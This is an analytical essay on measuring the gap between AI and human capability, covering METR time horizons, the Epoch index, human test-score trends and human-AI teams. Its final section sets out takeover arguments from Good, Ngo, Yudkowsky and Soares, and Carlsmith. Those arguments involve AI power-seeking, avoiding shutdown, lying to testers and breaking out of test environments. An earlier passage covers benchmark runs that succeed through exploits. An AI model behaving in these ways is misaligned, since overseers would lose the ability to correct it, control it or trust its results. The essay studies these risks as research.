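Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the whole curve relating task length to success. Each halving of task length raises the odds of success by about half, so it takes more than three halvings to raise them from even (50%) to four to one (80%).

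The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an AI system can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A model's success rate also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being half on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

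A time horizon also doesn't directly measure the capability gap. METR times only the people who succeed, so a model with a one-week horizon fails half the time on tasks that somebody finished in a week. It may be less reliable than that person but much faster. A growing horizon means that AI is covering more of the range of human work, but we'd need human success rates under the same conditions to say who is ahead at each task length.

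### How far to trust a single horizon

Because the curve is so shallow, small changes in the results move the horizon a long way. If Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 60% instead of 50% on tasks of just under five hours, its odds of success would be 1.5 to one instead of even. If the odds improved by the same factor at every length, the horizon would double to nearly ten hours. This is why cheating matters so much. If one run in ten succeeds through an exploit, METR could report five hours or ten, depending on whether it counts those runs as successes or failures. METR flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people review them before it settles the score.

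Long tasks are also scarce. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, found only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, and therefore warned that getting one or two more of them right would raise a model's horizon significantly. The statistical intervals are wide as a result. For Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gives a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower end, a difference of more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate METR has reported. METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy," and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

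METR's methods add uncertainty to the estimates. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When it changed its tasks that January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for GPT-4 fell.

The long-run trend is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. After the January change, METR (2026) found the same doubling time as before, 196 days, although the earliest models kept their old estimates in both calculations. Models take the same tasks, so they share some of the error, which cancels when METR compares them. One model's horizon could be wrong by a factor of three without casting doubt on the growth since 2019. A change in the growth rate over the last few months is much harder to detect.

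### The update of November 2026

A benchmark without a fixed maximum can still run out of hard tasks. By February 2026, METR (2026) considered even its enlarged task suite nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It released a new suite on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence about publicly available models' abilities that could speed up AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

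The update found that the exponential trend continues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is

$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

or about tenfold growth in a year. A doubling time of 196 days gives only about 3.6-fold growth. After two years, the faster rate has multiplied the horizon by 100 and the slower one by 13, so the choice between them matters a great deal to anyone who extends the line.

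METR *estimates* that some tasks in the new suite would take people far longer than those in the old one. Estimates are hard to avoid for tasks this long, because timing enough professionals over several weeks would be slow and expensive. If METR overestimates every task by the same factor, the horizons will be too long but the doubling time won't change. If it overestimates the longest tasks by more than the short ones, AI progress will look faster than it is. Human completion times are uncertain in other tests of long projects too. In One Useful Thing, a newsletter about AI at work, Ethan Mollick describes a test by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package for $251. The estimate of how long human engineers would have needed ranged from 2 to 17 weeks. Mollick takes METR's results, along with two other series, as evidence of growth faster than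 exponential, but such imprecise estimates of human time can't show whether growth is exponential or faster.

METR has also tried comparing people and AI agents directly, using an "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that this is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI agent achieves more for the money, and above it people do. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under 2. Six models started from a recent record and could spend up to 10,000 dollars per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved on it by about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated horizons ranged from 0 to 3,300 dollars.

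Within a single task, AI can thus be ahead of people on small budgets and behind them on large ones. If the expenditure horizon rises, AI's lead on small budgets widens and people's lead on large budgets narrows. METR's figure for human work, about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, is rough because it is based on interviews with two contributors and one AI model's estimates of the effort involved.

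### The Epoch index and the report on Anthropic

Epoch AI deals with the ceiling problem by combining many benchmarks. In the method of Ho and colleagues, every model has a capability $C$, and every benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$. The model's expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

and a computer finds the values that fit all the known scores best. Models that have taken both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, much as a player who has met both amateurs and masters connects their ratings. When one benchmark reaches its ceiling, harder ones take over. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index.

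The index of the best models has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, offers the rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months, close to METR's latest figure. The agreement is only limited confirmation, because both measures cover many of the same models and favour tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI separately found acceleration on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may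 not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

Nobody has tested a group of people on all the benchmarks in the index, so it shows how fast AI is improving but not how people would score.

The most disputed measurement of the year relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, was that the company's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds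 up the development of its successors), Rodriguez says the data included three internal models stronger than any on public release.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, it attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty. In informal polls, staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

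There are good reasons to be careful with the factor of two. It compares recent growth with growth from 2023 to 2025, which METR acknowledges may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 30% higher than it was in that period, the factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. Naam adds that Anthropic spent part of the time catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The 14 points a year on the public index and OpenAI's 16.4 also don't amount to a doubling across the industry, though Mowshowitz reasonably replies that a public index misses unreleased models, where the acceleration is clearest.

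Outsiders can't settle the matter from the public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An outsider should probably treat the factor of two as the informed judgement of people who saw the data, and give the range of 1.3 to 3 as much attention as that central estimate.

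### Naam's objection

Naam accepts that models do very well on benchmarks but denies that this shows what they can do in ordinary work, even in AI research, where the benchmarks should fit best. OpenAI and Google have both published data on how often AI agents succeed at real tasks from their staff. Naam finds that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates of these task lengths from Epoch's index are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very fast progress, are more than 100 times too long.

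His explanation is that benchmark builders choose tidy tasks because they need ones that a program can mark. Witkin makes a similar complaint in *Against the METR graph* and quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, rarely require care with limited resources, and rarely penalize mistakes. Real requests are often vague, depend on what happened last week, and may have no agreed standard of success.

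METR agrees with much of this. It says that its tasks are cleaner than real work, that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. It also compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire who has never seen the project. An experienced insider may need far less time, up to 10 times less by Naam's estimate. That could explain much of his 33-fold discrepancy, because a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take a newcomer more than two hours. Even so, METR's chart would be a poor forecast of what AI can do for experienced staff.

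A constant discrepancy would matter less than it seems. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, AI's performance on real work would trail the benchmark by a year and a half. Naam's claim that the discrepancy is growing is more damaging. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend predicts. If that continues, performance on real work will fall further behind the benchmark every month, and tenfold growth on METR's tasks will be weak evidence of how quickly AI is gaining on people at their jobs.

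OpenAI's figures at lower levels of reliability point the other way. *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October the company's agents went from 23% to 46% success on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete around one time in four more than doubled in seven months.

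Both findings can be true, because some failures have nothing to do with task length, such as when a researcher asks for something impossible or a tool is broken. If 15% of all tasks fail for such reasons, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve like that of Opus 4.5, this alone would make the 80% horizon about ten times shorter, and the agent could get much better at long tasks while its 80% horizon barely moved. Naam raised OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and says that the uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much. But the 80% horizon is so sensitive to these failures that nobody can trust its growth over four months without a good estimate of how often they occur.

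As the agents improve, staff may also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI warns that its figures depend on what people choose to delegate. The internal data also lack a human baseline, because nobody has measured how often a colleague with the same instructions would have delivered what the researcher wanted on the first attempt.

Naam has shown that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI agents can reliably do at work, but not yet that agents are improving slowly at real work, because a few months of data from one company support different answers at different levels of reliability. For tasks with checkable answers, AI capability is growing fast on all these measures. This widens the gap on short tasks of this kind, where agents already succeed reliably and finish sooner than people. On long ones, people with the right background are probably still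 more reliable, but AI is catching up.

### Judgement and physical work

METR's November suite also includes tasks without a checkable answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, says the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

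A likely reason is the way developers train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check each answer in seconds. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take years to appear and experts may still disagree about it.

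OpenAI's researchers see a similar divide. iXBT reports that they say people are still better at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They also say the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came mostly from people. One of them was not at all sure this advantage would last.

People are ahead on tasks like these, so AI progress would narrow the gap. It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing, or how fast. A model that produces no useful designs gets the lowest possible score, whether it is nearly good enough or far from it. If next year's models produce a few useful designs, they could have improved a lot or only just enough to meet METR's standard. Scores for philosophical arguments may be more informative, because they can show models getting gradually closer to human performance.

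These measures leave out physical work. The nearest evidence concerns perception. When METR applied its method to other fields, it also found exponential growth, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A reader of Mollick's newsletter objected that, for her, real work means planting, cooking, walking the dog and feeding a baby. People are clearly ahead at most of these tasks, and better robots would reduce their lead. To find out how quickly, researchers would need a set of physical tasks, the times people take to do them, and the results of successive generations of robots on them.

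## How human ability is changing

The gap between human and AI capability widens only if AI improves faster than people do. The abilities of someone working alone, someone using AI, and an organisation with thousands of members are changing at different rates, so whether the gap is widening depends on which of these we compare with AI.

### People without AI

For most of the twentieth century, each generation scored higher on intelligence tests than the one before. Psychologists call this the *Flynn effect*, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. IQ tests have an average of 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. According to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, two large meta-analyses found a rise of about three points per decade. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*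 (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports a worldwide rise of about 30 points from 1909 to 2013.

Much of the 30-point rise in IQ scores between 1909 and 2013 must be in something narrower than general intelligence, such as practice with abstract puzzles. If the whole rise were in general intelligence, the average person of 2013 would have been more intelligent than about 98% of the people of 1909, and the average person of 1909, who would score about 70 today, would have been near the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes that. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) also supports the narrower explanation. In children aged 7 to 15, the gains differed across parts of the test and weren't consistently larger on the parts that best reflect general ability.

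In several countries the rise has since stopped or reversed. The best evidence on the cause comes from Norway, where the army tested nearly all young men. Scores rose for men born between 1962 and 1975, then fell for those born up to 1991. Some researchers feared that less able parents were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested this by comparing brothers. Younger brothers don't on average inherit worse genes than older ones, so a decline caused by changes in which families had children should disappear when brothers are compared.

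*Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) found that the decline in scores also appears between brothers. A simple comparison of brothers showed a smaller decline than the comparison across families. But the two declines matched once the researchers accounted for changes in how first and later sons were raised, the tendency of top scorers' brothers to score closer to average, and missing results. Missing results mattered because more men had no score towards the end of the period, and those men tended to have low-scoring brothers. Since the declines matched, the cause must be something in the environment that changed over time and affected brothers differently, though the study doesn't identify it.

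Changes in how well the tests measure ability may explain part of the decline in scores. Norwegian scores fell most in arithmetic and vocabulary, and *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites researchers who blame calculators and outdated word lists. A young man isn't less intelligent than his father just because he doesn't know a word that people stopped using in 1980. To show that ability has fallen, researchers have to check that equally able people from different years have the same chance of answering each question correctly.

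Oberleiter and colleagues made that check with 19,474 German 15-year-olds, who had 14 minutes to complete 16 sequences of geometric figures. Scores fell by about five IQ points per decade between 2012 and 2022, and the questions worked the same way throughout, which makes the decline harder to dismiss. However, it concerns one kind of reasoning in one country, and most of it came between 2012 and 2018, when the test also moved from paper to computer. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that overall scores in Austria were still rising between 2005 and 2018.

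School tests show a broader decline. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a test of 15-year-olds called PISA. The 2025 round covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. Between 2015 and 2025, average scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading, 22 in mathematics and 7 in science (OECD, 2026). About 20 points correspond to a year of learning, although the OECD warns against applying that conversion mechanically. Outside the OECD, scores fell less, by 16 points in reading and 8 in mathematics.

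It is hard to know how much of the decline is lost ability and how much is lost effort. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* concludes that measurement problems are unlikely to explain the decline, but it also reports that students said they tried less than in earlier rounds and that scores fell most in the later parts of the reading test. The share of students who rushed through simple sentences and got them wrong rose from 6.6% in 2018 to 11.4% in 2025, according to Qazinform's *PISA 2025*. For many purposes the distinction doesn't matter much, because an employee who lacks either the ability or the willingness to read a long contract carefully won't do it.

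The averages also don't show the growing gap between the strongest and weakest students. In science, the top tenth of students have scored about the same since 2006, while the bottom tenth have fallen to their lowest level yet. Anyone comparing AI with the most able people therefore can't assume that those people are getting worse.

Adults show a similar but milder pattern. The OECD tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 2022 and 2023. In the 27 countries and economies that had also taken part in an earlier round, literacy had improved in 2, held steady in 14 and declined in 11, according to the OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*. Numeracy had improved in 8, held steady in 12 and declined in 7. Ageing and migration may account for part of the decline, because older people and immigrants often score lower on these tests.

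AI can't have caused most of this decline. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, but PISA reading scores peaked around 2012, and the adult survey was nearly over before many people had used a chatbot. Half of the fall in reading scores since 2015 came between 2022 and 2025, so AI may have contributed to the latest part. Students who said they used AI to draft their writing assignments did worse than those who said they didn't, but this may only be because weaker students are more likely to use it.

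These trends barely affect how fast AI is pulling ahead of unaided people. Even when the Flynn effect was strong, it raised the average IQ by three points in ten years, while the best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. The decline in reading matters more for how well people can use AI. Schleicher, in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, points out that students have become worse at tasks such as evaluating information and combining several pieces of evidence, which a reader must do to judge a chatbot's answer.

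### What using AI does to skill

The most widely cited evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths. Comparing only procedures done without the system, they found that the doctors detected at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. The review found no other direct study of this kind.

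Nobody assigned the procedures at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors were also busier. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, according to Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Fatigue alone could make doctors miss more growths. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. If AI was responsible, the doctors had probably become less watchful rather than less able, which might be easier to reverse.

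*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, reports a small randomised trial of how AI assistance affects learning. The 52 participants, mostly junior programmers, were asked to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%. The AI group hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what either group would have learned over months.

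Other evidence suggests that AI can build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so a single gifted trainee could have changed the result.

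The improvement in professional Go is much better documented. In 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a later program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023). The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves were better than earlier new moves.

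The difference probably depends on whether people try the task themselves before using AI. Go professionals are not allowed to use AI in tournaments, so they have to find each move themselves and can compare it with the program's choice afterwards. A doctor whose screen marks a growth before she has noticed it gets less practice at noticing. The same software could have either effect, depending on when people use it. This also limits what we can predict about workplaces, because employers mostly buy AI to save time, and trying a task before looking at the answer saves none.

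### People working with AI

If people can always use AI, their unaided ability may be the wrong thing to measure. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations did worse on tasks that involved making a decision than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. They tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone.

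The systems in those experiments are now very old, but simple arithmetic explains the pattern and suggests how it changes as AI improves. Suppose an AI system is right with probability $a$, and a person reviews every answer. She corrects a share $c$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $f$ of the right ones. Together they score

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

so she improves the result only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

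Take a reviewer who corrects half of the system's mistakes and spoils 4% of its correct answers.

| AI alone | AI with the reviewer | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.8% | +6.8 |
| 90% | 91.4% | +1.4 |
| 99% | 95.5% | −3.5 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Once the system is right more than about 93% of the time, her review lowers accuracy, because the system makes so few mistakes that she spoils more answers than she corrects. She would improve the 99% system only if she spoiled fewer than about one in 200 of its correct answers.

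In practice $c$ and $f$ won't stay fixed. A better system's mistakes may be harder to find, which would make the reviewer even less useful. But she may know something the system doesn't, such as what a client really wants or what a patient said on the way out. She can then add a great deal by leaving most answers alone and stepping in where her information matters, even if she is less accurate than the system overall. A reviewer who has no such information and can't tell the system's good answers from its bad ones should leave them all alone if accuracy is the only goal.

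Later experiments with programmers show how quickly such findings become outdated. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. In February 2026, METR reported that newer data suggested a speedup but were too uncertain to rule out no effect, partly because some developers no longer wanted to do tasks in which they might have to work without AI. If this reluctance becomes common, researchers will struggle to measure what people can do on their own, at least among those who use AI most.

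In *Position*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that AI researchers should test people and AI together much more often, in what they call "centaur evaluations". Many people would solve the same writing or coding task, each with the help of one of several models, and researchers would compare the results. Such a test could reward a model for being helpful and easy to understand, which tests of AI alone tend to miss. The results would be most informative if people without AI and models without people also did the same tasks, because otherwise a high joint score could come entirely from the model.

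It is difficult to say whether AI is pulling ahead of people who use it, because anyone can match an AI system's score by accepting all of its answers. Measured by results, people with good access to AI need never fall far behind it, provided they know when to defer. But their own contribution to those results can shrink. When OpenAI's model refuted Erdős's conjecture, people had little to do except choose the problem and check the proof.

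### Organised groups

Firms, scientific fields and states can do things that none of their members could do alone, for reasons that have little to do with how clever the members are. People can specialise, so an aircraft maker can employ experts on engines, wing structure and safety law without any of them understanding the whole aircraft. Groups can work on many parts of a problem at once. They keep what they learn after members leave, so a physics student today starts from results that took centuries to establish. States also have the legal authority to raise taxes and enforce contracts.

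Groups can also correct their members' mistakes. If each person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and among 101 people about 98%. This improvement depends on independence. If everybody relies on the same misleading newspaper, a vote among 101 people may be no better than one person's judgement.

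A crowd isn't necessarily stronger than its best member. In 1999, more than 50,000 people voted over the internet on moves in a chess game against Garry Kasparov, and he won. Voting on each move is a poor way to carry out a long plan. Groups outperform individuals when they can divide the work well and recognise the better idea when somebody has it, so organisation matters as much as numbers.

Better individual tools therefore don't translate directly into a better organisation. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric one and gained little. According to Narayanan, it took 40 years to learn to put power wherever it was needed and to rearrange factories around the assembly line, which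 also required new ways of training and hiring workers. He expects firms to take decades to reorganise around AI, and says they have barely begun even in software. Anthropic may be a small example. METR's estimate of the speedup for the whole company was far below what some Anthropic staff reported for themselves, and Narayanan's argument would predict a difference in that direction.

AI may change organisations faster than electricity did, because software spreads more quickly than machinery and an AI agent can help with the reorganisation. Narayanan makes an exception for discontinuities such as recursive self-improvement, though he doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

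One person's ability is a poor measure of humanity's. An AI system may beat every chemist on a chemistry test and still be unable to do what a chemical company does, which includes running plants, winning the trust of regulators and noticing when a shipment is late. Testing one copy of a model against one person may also understate what AI can do, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. The copies can divide up work, but they are likely to share many mistakes, so a vote among them would add less than a vote among people who think differently.

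AI's lead over unaided individuals is almost certainly growing on tasks with checkable answers where it is already ahead. This conclusion depends little on changes in human ability, since even a reversal of the decline in test scores would hardly slow the growth. Whether AI is pulling ahead of people who use it is much less certain, because the results people get with AI improve as the models do, and few experiments measure what the person contributes. Organised groups are still far ahead of AI at most of what they do, so AI progress is probably narrowing that gap. This gap is the hardest of the three to measure because no existing test can be given to both a language model and an organisation such as a government.

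## The argument that a large enough gap endangers people

The classic argument for danger concerns an AI system that is better than everyone at nearly everything, including the skills people use to stay in charge. A lead in a single skill can be harmless. Chess engines, for example, have been far ahead of every human player for about twenty years without endangering anyone.

### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

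The mathematician I. J. Good made the first well-known version of the argument in the mid-1960s. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

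Whether an explosion happens depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The machines could complete any number of redesigns within 24 months. But if each redesign takes 50% longer than the last, because the easy improvements come first, four of them take more than eight years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that AI's large role in programming new AI systems may be an early stage of an explosion. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which would fit either the start of an explosion or a one-time speedup that soon levels off.

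The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, asked whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. He called this the "gorilla problem", as AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* records. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do with the forests. A farmer who wants their land can endanger them without hating them.

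In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo turned the comparison into an explicit argument with four premises. He calls it the second species argument because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. This premise is about the gap. Ngo means a general skill at understanding the world, so a collection of records at separate tasks wouldn't be enough.
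2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale, long-term goals. This is about autonomy.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want, because human wishes are complicated and the existing tools for shaping an AI system's goals are inadequate. This is about goals.
4. The systems will gain control of humanity's future. This is partly about the gap, because they would win through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. It is also about coordination among people. Ngo adds that the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are and how tightly people constrain them.

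Ngo is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second, which concerns autonomy. He judges each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. He points out that humans succeeded because of their relentless drive to survive as well as their intelligence, and a highly intelligent system without such a drive might never try to control anything. In his version of the argument, the gap is dangerous in combination with autonomy, misaligned goals and poor coordination.

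The argument also needs a reason why a system with the wrong goals would seek power. The usual answer is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to sell shoes would both benefit from having more computers and not being switched off. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), this idea supports two claims, that misaligned systems would seek power and that alignment is difficult because power would help with all but a few useful goals.

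But agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Most people would find a million dollars useful, yet few rob banks. Some are afraid of getting caught, and others think robbery is wrong. A large enough advantage over the police would remove the fear, but people who think robbery is wrong would still think so. In the same way, a widening gap could make power-seeking safer for a system that is already inclined to it, without creating the inclination.

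Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the most pessimistic version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to keep people alive and would win any conflict with them. They compare this to playing chess against Stockfish, where a person can be sure of losing without being able to predict the engine's moves. They also argue that people couldn't learn from their mistakes, because the first failure with a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone.

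The chess comparison assumes both sides start with equal pieces. An engine that starts with only its king can't win, and people currently hold nearly all the money, factories and weapons. The claim about mistakes assumes weaker systems won't teach developers what they need to know. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith expects weaker systems to lie or break out of test environments while people can still correct them, and calls such incidents "warning shots", but he doubts they will be enough. Training that punishes lying may only teach a system to avoid lies that people detect, and more capable systems are better at predicting what people will detect.

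Even with these objections, there is a case that the danger is serious, but not that harm is nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to saying that the gap is dangerous by itself, because they believe current training methods will always produce bad goals. But their argument still depends on both the goals and the gap, so it would fail if there were a reliable way to give AI systems the intended goals.

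### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what power over people would let them do. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

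| Premise | Probability | Does it depend on the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Yes, by definition |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Slightly |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | Partly, through deception |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | Partly |
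| This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | Yes |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

Multiplying them gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5%. Someone who is sure that companies will build such systems can set the first two factors to 1, and the result is then about 10%.

That calculation probably leaves out how an earlier arrival would affect the third premise. When Carlsmith gave that premise 40%, he noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If the systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time, and the probability should perhaps be higher. Raising it to 60% would bring the total to about 15%.

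The gap still affects the calculation when the first two factors are set to 1, because the fifth factor depends heavily on it. Carlsmith says that the success of a system's bid for power depends on both its own capability and the strength of the opposition, which includes governments, companies and the AI systems that people still control. He warns that a system could outperform the best individual workers by a wide margin and still be weaker than the best human organisations with the best technology. The relevant gap is therefore between AI and humanity with its institutions. With the first two factors at 1, the total is about 2.5% if the fifth factor is 10%, and about 22% if it is 90%.

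A wider gap could also raise the third and fourth factors. Carlsmith observes that adults can easily spot children's lies, but that it is harder to catch a liar much cleverer than yourself. If misaligned systems can fool the people who test them, more of those systems will look safe enough to use. If a wide gap raised the third, fourth and fifth factors to 60%, 80% and 70%, the total would be about 32%, again with the first two at 1. But if alignment were easy and the third factor were only 1%, the total would stay below 1% however wide the gap became. In this estimate, the gap is therefore important but not enough by itself to make the risk high.

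In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the six premises, so it doesn't show whether he had become more worried about the capability gap or about AI systems' goals.

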